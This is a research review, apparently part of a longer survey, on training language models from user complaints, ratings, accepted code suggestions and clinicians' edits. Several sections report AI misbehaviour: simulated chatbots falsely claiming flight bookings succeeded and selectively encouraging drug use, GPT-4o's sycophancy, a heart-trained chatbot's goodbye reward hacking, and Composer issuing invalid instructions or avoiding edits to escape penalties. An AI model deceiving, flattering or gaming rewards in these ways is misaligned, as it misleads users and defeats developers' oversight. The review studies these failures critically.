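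The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat conversations. Higher scores are better, and the two tests use different scales.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
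|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers from scratch, after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. Training on LMSYS conversations had the same effect on WildBench, but on MT-Bench only Vicuna improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

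### The case that judges miss the improvement

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who also wrote the 2024 study of natural feedback, responded in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints do help but that LLM judges fail to detect the benefit.

A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised answers that real users had complained about. Each model revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger Gemini model checked whether each revision had resolved the complaint. In a separate test, it picked the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

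| Result on 1,000 real complaints | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved without seeing the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Resolved after seeing the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |

The judge should do better when only the revision made with the complaint resolved it. Yet the judge still preferred the revision that left the complaint unresolved in 63% of 215 such cases for the large model and 40% of 274 for the small model.

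These numbers are weaker evidence than they look because the scoring is partly circular. A revision counted as successful if it did what the complaint asked, but only one of the two revisers had read the complaint. When people checked 63 of these decisions, they agreed only weakly with the model (kappa of 0.24), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be scoring errors.

The complaints had also been filtered. Another model first removed those that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% passed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is clear, but a model that learned from it would give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Liu and colleagues didn't remove such complaints, which may explain part of the disagreement. That would also explain why their reward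 model gave lower scores to answers based on a complaint that wasn't in its input.

The best evidence for biased judges comes from answers with planted errors. A model inserted one error at a time into answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about mathematics and code. For example, it could remove the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The researchers therefore knew what a correct revision had to fix, and people agreed well with the scoring (kappa 0.81). Simulated complaints raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one.

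For the large model, only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error in 205 cases. The judge preferred that revision just 55% of the time. Yet when it compared the original answer with the corrupted one, which differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes to style, which seem to have distracted the judge from the error.

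Don-Yehiya and colleagues also propose that models are bad at judging errors they can't fix themselves. Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct revision 88% of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with a complaint. However, some errors may be harder both to fix and to judge.

Complaints that included the fix raised the share of planted errors that were fixed by about 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Complaints that only named the problem raised it by 6 and 17 points, and messages like "Wrong" raised it by 3 and 10.

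### What an informed judge prefers

Judges choose differently when they know what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers to fit the preferences users had expressed in their feedback. A GPT-4 judge often favored answers written without those preferences, but when the researchers showed it the preferences as a checklist, it chose the answers written to fit them more than 70% of the time.

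This doesn't fully defend the use of complaints. Liu and colleagues gave the reward model the complaint in half of the tests, and even then it didn't give higher scores to the answers that used the complaint. Biased judging of individual revisions also doesn't explain the low WildBench scores, since those came from new requests that nobody had complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to, but they trained no models, so they didn't test whether training on the repaired answer helps the next user.

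Jin and colleagues did train a model and found a benefit. They had a Llama model with eight billion weights rewrite answers that users had criticized, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites. They trained a second copy on new answers that Llama had written without seeing the old answer or the criticism. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations to infer the user's preferences, then compared both models' answers with ChatGPT's original answers.

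The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons, the copy trained without criticism won 46.3%, and the copy trained with criticism won 52.0%, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Much of the benefit came from a second attempt, as in the older experiments with annotators' critiques. Ten people also preferred the copy trained with criticism to the untrained model 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the copy trained without criticism.

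The gain also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Without this step, the gain shrank to about a tenth. So they agree with Liu and colleagues that raw criticism from users is noisy, but differ on how much a developer can recover from it.

### Comparing probabilities before and after the complaint

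Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting altogether. Their method, published in March 2026, uses the original answer and asks how the model would have felt its way through it had it known what the user would say next. Call the conversation up to that point x, the answer y and the user's follow-up o. Training then has four steps:

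1. The model reads x and computes the probability of each token in y.
2. It computes these probabilities again with o added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use this future message as guidance.
3. Each token gets a score, the difference between the two logarithms: log p(y | x, o) − log p(y | x). Both probabilities also take into account the tokens that come earlier in y.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable, when the model sees only x.

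Suppose the user replies "too stiff" to the late-delivery email. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scores might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 40% | 10% | −1.39 |
| regret | 50% | 20% | −0.92 |
| to | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| inform | 90% | 88% | −0.02 |
| Friday (the new delivery date) | 70% | 77% | +0.10 |

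Training would mainly make "We regret" less likely. The score for "to inform" hardly changes, because those words follow naturally after "We regret". The delivery date becomes slightly more likely. In effect, the model uses the two-word critique to mark the faulty words, so the user doesn't have to.

The scores in real examples look sensible too. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative scores. When the user moved on to an unrelated sum, the scores stayed close to zero, so a change of subject should do little damage.

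The mathematical justification is weaker. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the score reflects the user's hidden reward under assumptions they call idealized, including that the model updates on the follow-up according to Bayes' rule. Taken literally, Bayes' rule could even shift the score in the wrong direction, since the complaint "too stiff" is evidence that the draft was stiff. The method works because the model is prompted to treat the complaint as guidance and can follow it.

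Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) observe that models often struggle to learn from corrections during a conversation. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, they propose extra training to fix this.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 chosen at random.

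| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear in every test with the selected conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on AlpacaEval (from 37.9 to 46.1) but got slightly worse at mathematics and code. Supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come just from copying those answers. The study lacks a model trained with the follow-ups shuffled between conversations, which would show how much the gains depend on what users wrote.

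The method may suit personalization better than general training, because when a model learns from only one person, it doesn't matter whether anyone else shares that person's tastes. In tests with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. But the method can't distinguish reasonable preferences from harmful ones, so a user could gradually train away a model's safeguards.

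### Learning different things from different parts of a message

One message can contain several kinds of feedback. After asking for an email about a delivery that is a week late, a user might write, "It's one week, not two. Keep it to four lines. And write a text to my boss." Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split such messages into parts and train on each part differently. Their method, from August 2026, has a model sort the parts by their relation to the original request:

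| Part of the message | Label | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| "It's one week, not two" | Fix: every acceptable answer must get this right | Changes how the model answers by default |
| "Keep it to four lines" | Spec: one of several acceptable ways to answer | Teaches a second component when to suggest this kind of change |
| "Write a text to my boss" | Null: no usable lesson for the original request | None |

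The default behavior comes from applying Kleine Buening and colleagues' method only to the fixes. The second component reads each request and the model's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a revision. In real feedback, Qwen3-8B labeled 43% of the parts as specs, 38% as null and 19% as fixes, the parts that justify changing the model for everyone.

Li and colleagues compared the approaches on MemoryBench, a test in which a language model plays the user. The table shows average scores, and higher is better.

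| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Whole messages, with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Fixes and specs, kept separate | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Ministral scored 51.1 when the researchers taught it both fixes and specs as default behavior, no better than when they ignored the specs. The vegan recipe example would lead us to expect this, since a preference that fits one request doesn't help as a general rule. The full method has an advantage over the others because it can revise an answer before the user sees it, but it did so for fewer than a fifth of the answers in each test.

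Training on real users' feedback helped less. It raised Ministral's win rate on new requests from real users by only about one percentage point, although scores rose by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Lower-quality feedback may be one reason. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, well founded, specific and possible to act on. Feedback from simulated users met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a developer can learn from the same number of real messages.

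## Deployed products: ratings, accepted suggestions and edits

A follow-up message states a complaint in words. Most other reactions that products record are wordless: users click a thumb, press a key to accept a suggestion, or change a draft before they use it. These records are plentiful and come from people with something at stake. But people do these things to get on with their own tasks, so developers have to infer what each action implies about the model's output. With the late-delivery email, the obvious inference can easily be wrong:

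| What the user does | Obvious inference | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the draft a thumbs up | The email is good | The reply praised the user, or the user is politely ending the chat |
| Accepts a suggested phrase | The phrase is right | It saved some typing, and the user will fix it later |
| Adds "sorry again about the mix-up in March" | The draft should have mentioned March | Only the user knew about March |

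### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On April 27 the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

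Some of this account is fact and some is inference. OpenAI knows that the update included an additional reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, as well as changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The company's explanation of what went wrong is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. It believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The account doesn't include a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, describes ratings as a regular part of how the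 company shapes its models and says that this update focused too much on short-term feedback.

Ratings also helped the update pass its final test. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use the model. These users seemed to like the update. A model rewarded in training for thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were misleading.

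Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision and said that concerns about a model's behavior could block future launches even when users react well. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

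### A simulated warning from 2024

Half a year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the effects of training on users' approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played the users and rated the replies of a Llama model with eight billion weights. Training made replies with a thumbs up more probable and those with a thumbs down less probable. The retrained model then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated.

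In one setting, a simulated user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot would claim the booking had succeeded or try to talk the user out of the trip.

Another setting tested whether a model would treat some users differently. People told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and only some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when those who did made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Such a model is hard to catch, and it scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

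Safeguards helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in safety data did little to change the behavior, even at 75% of the training data. They also used a language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

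No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the simulated users' bad incentives. The study shows what can happen when a model is trained on exploitable feedback, but not how often real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues consider it plausible that at least a small minority do, which would be enough to cause the same problem if the 2% result holds in real products.

### Training on hearts in a live chatbot

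Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested this kind of training on real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of the company's AI chatbot can attach a heart to a response, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart.

They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with users staying. Users who gave hearts to a share of responses ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. Retention is valuable to the company, but it doesn't prove that the answers were good for the user.

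Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three got the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
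| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The last version earned 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, fell by 16%. Safety scores fell too. These declines are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which mentions an increase of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The middle version lost much less, but its gain in hearts is less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to 19%.

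The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Users often gave a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the most heavily trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

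The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

This is better evidence of the effect of rewarding reactions than OpenAI's account, because the three versions differed in only one respect. But the comparison measured tone and helpfulness, not whether the chatbot agreed with false claims.

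### Whether users reward flattery

Anthropic's ratings show more directly what users approve of. *Who's in Charge?* reports that conversations in which Claude might distort what users believe, value or do got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. When the distortion seemed to have actually happened, ratings were above average for distorted beliefs but well below average for distorted value judgments and actions. People may notice when a chatbot has led them into a bad decision but not when it has given them a false belief, since a false belief feels the same as a true one.

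Some groups show a similar tendency when choosing between answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

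| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Preferring agreement is reasonable when the user is right, which accounts for part of the overall gap. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points for invalid moral claims, such as a user insisting that they treated a friend fairly when they didn't. It comes from Arena, the collection most like a live product because its voters judge answers to their own requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that the collections also differ in content and instructions, so the voters being users may not explain the whole difference.

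Most sycophancy probably doesn't come from ratings and choices, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, with three to eight billion parameters, after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

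The thumbs data could still have contributed to sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because Yang and colleagues studied ordinary preference training, whereas OpenAI added a reward from live ratings to a model already in use. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how such a reward could make an existing tendency worse. If people's judgments favor answers that accept the user's premise, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, and optimization then strengthens the model's tendency to agree. The paper proposes a limit on training that prevents sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model.

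### A reward for accepted code

Programmers give a different kind of feedback when they accept or ignore suggested code. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts what a programmer will do next. If the programmer presses the Tab key, the editor makes the suggested change. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company quickly collects many accepted and rejected suggestions.

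Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on them. Bad suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

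0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15 and should be shown, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15 and should not. The reward encourages the model to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance, without a separate filter trained to predict acceptance. The real reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and the possibility of moving on to another place in the code.

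The method requires on-policy data, meaning that each update has to use suggestions made by the current model. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and starts the next training step, all within one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions would stay about the same. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70. On these figures, programmers benefit from fewer interruptions rather than more accepted code. Jackson and colleagues report no measure of whether the accepted code was correct.

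### Why accepted code can still be wrong

Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is quicker than checking the code, and programmers can do it before they have run anything. The reward for an accepted suggestion is the same whether the programmer accepted it because it was nearly right and easy to fix, or deleted it a minute later.

A high acceptance rate can also come from suggesting only what is easy. GitHub originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for acceptance. *The road to better completions* explains that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for instance, is almost always right but saves only one keystroke. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports that a new model increased this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

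Rewarding longer suggestions led an early version of the new model to pad them with comments, until GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

Acceptance depends on the programmer as well as the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with a record of accepting more, and to follow longer gaps between suggestions. A model that used such patterns could predict the developer's decision before the suggestion appeared, with 92.2% accuracy on data balanced between acceptances and rejections. So if one programmer accepts a suggestion and another rejects a similar one, the difference may reflect their habits more than the quality of the code.

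*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor turns users' later responses to the model's work into rewards and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

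Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. It has to issue instructions in a set format to read files or run commands, and the developers originally threw out examples with invalid instructions. The model began to issue invalid instructions on tasks it would probably fail, so the developers started counting them as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognize because it looked like good behavior. The developers noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

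Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each trick a model finds reveals a flaw in the training system. They say a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. Whether users keep the code is a better sign of that than whether they pressed a key to accept it, but it misses faults that nobody has noticed, such as a security hole that can remain in code for years.

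### What clinicians add to AI-drafted notes

Edits can teach a model the wrong thing, though they seem safer to learn from because the user supplies better text and takes responsibility for it. For example, some medical software drafts a note from a recording of a patient's visit, and the clinician edits the draft before signing it. The clinician may add a test result that arrived later, or something they observed but didn't say aloud. These edits belong in the patient's record, but nothing in the recording supports them, so a model trained on them can learn to invent test results.

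Jeong and colleagues estimate how often clinicians make such edits, using de-identified records of 30,000 visits across more than 50 specialties in the United States. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 20 and judged 80% of the flags correct. Multiplying the two figures gives 45.6%, which they report as "more than 45%".

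The estimate is rough. With 16 of 20 flags correct, sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 52% of notes. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits that the model missed, which would raise the figure. Even at 33%, a developer who trains on every edited note would often be training on information the model didn't have.

To decide which edits are worth learning from, the researchers classify each one in three ways:

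| Question | Suitable for training | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit change the medical content? | Clinical: "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Non-clinical: a paragraph becomes a list |
| If so, does the model's input support the change? | Grounded: adds a drug that the input mentions but the draft left out | Ungrounded: adds a lab result that isn't in the input |
| Would clinicians in general want it? | General: corrects a wrong dose | Personal: "year old" becomes "y.o." |

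The categories overlap only partly. Non-clinical edits are often personal, but so are some clinical ones, such as cutting detail to suit a doctor's preference. An ungrounded edit may well be correct, and may even be the most important change in the note.

### Training on raw and filtered edits

The real notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from a public collection of hospital records covering 5,821 patients' stays. Three small models drafted a summary of each stay from the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the clinician's actual summary, first in content and then in style. The edits were therefore simulated, although the facts they added came from clinicians. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable.

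GPT-5.5 also filtered the edits. It split each edited summary into separate changes, classified them and undid the unwanted ones. In the late-delivery email, this would remove the apology about March but keep the friendlier opening. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on either the raw or the filtered versions.

Training on the raw edits brought the summaries closer to what clinicians write, but made them less accurate:

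| Model | Match with clinicians' medical terms (0–1) | Accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion weights | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would conclude that the training had worked. Filtering out the ungrounded edits kept much of this improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. The filtered models also wrote more. Qwen's average summary grew from 109 to 220 words, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

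Nurse practitioners confirmed the difference on a small sample of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the untrained models' summaries better supported by the patient's notes than those from models trained on raw edits. When training left out the ungrounded edits, the resulting summaries were better supported in three cases and equally well supported in six.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm of raw edits. GPT-5.5 added every medical detail that the clinician's summary contained and the draft lacked, which nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts. A busy clinician would probably add less. Some details may also seem ungrounded only because the public records are incomplete. All the researchers have ties to Abridge, which sells software for drafting medical notes, so they have a commercial interest in showing that clinicians' edits are usable, though their findings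 about the weaknesses of raw edits suit that interest less well.

Filtering out personal edits as well had mixed effects. It gave the highest accuracy for Qwen and Llama, but the summaries matched the clinicians' less closely than when the personal edits stayed in. Some of the discarded edits may have been useful to everyone, because GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on what was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. Jeong and colleagues didn't test whether personal edits could help a model adapt to individual doctors.
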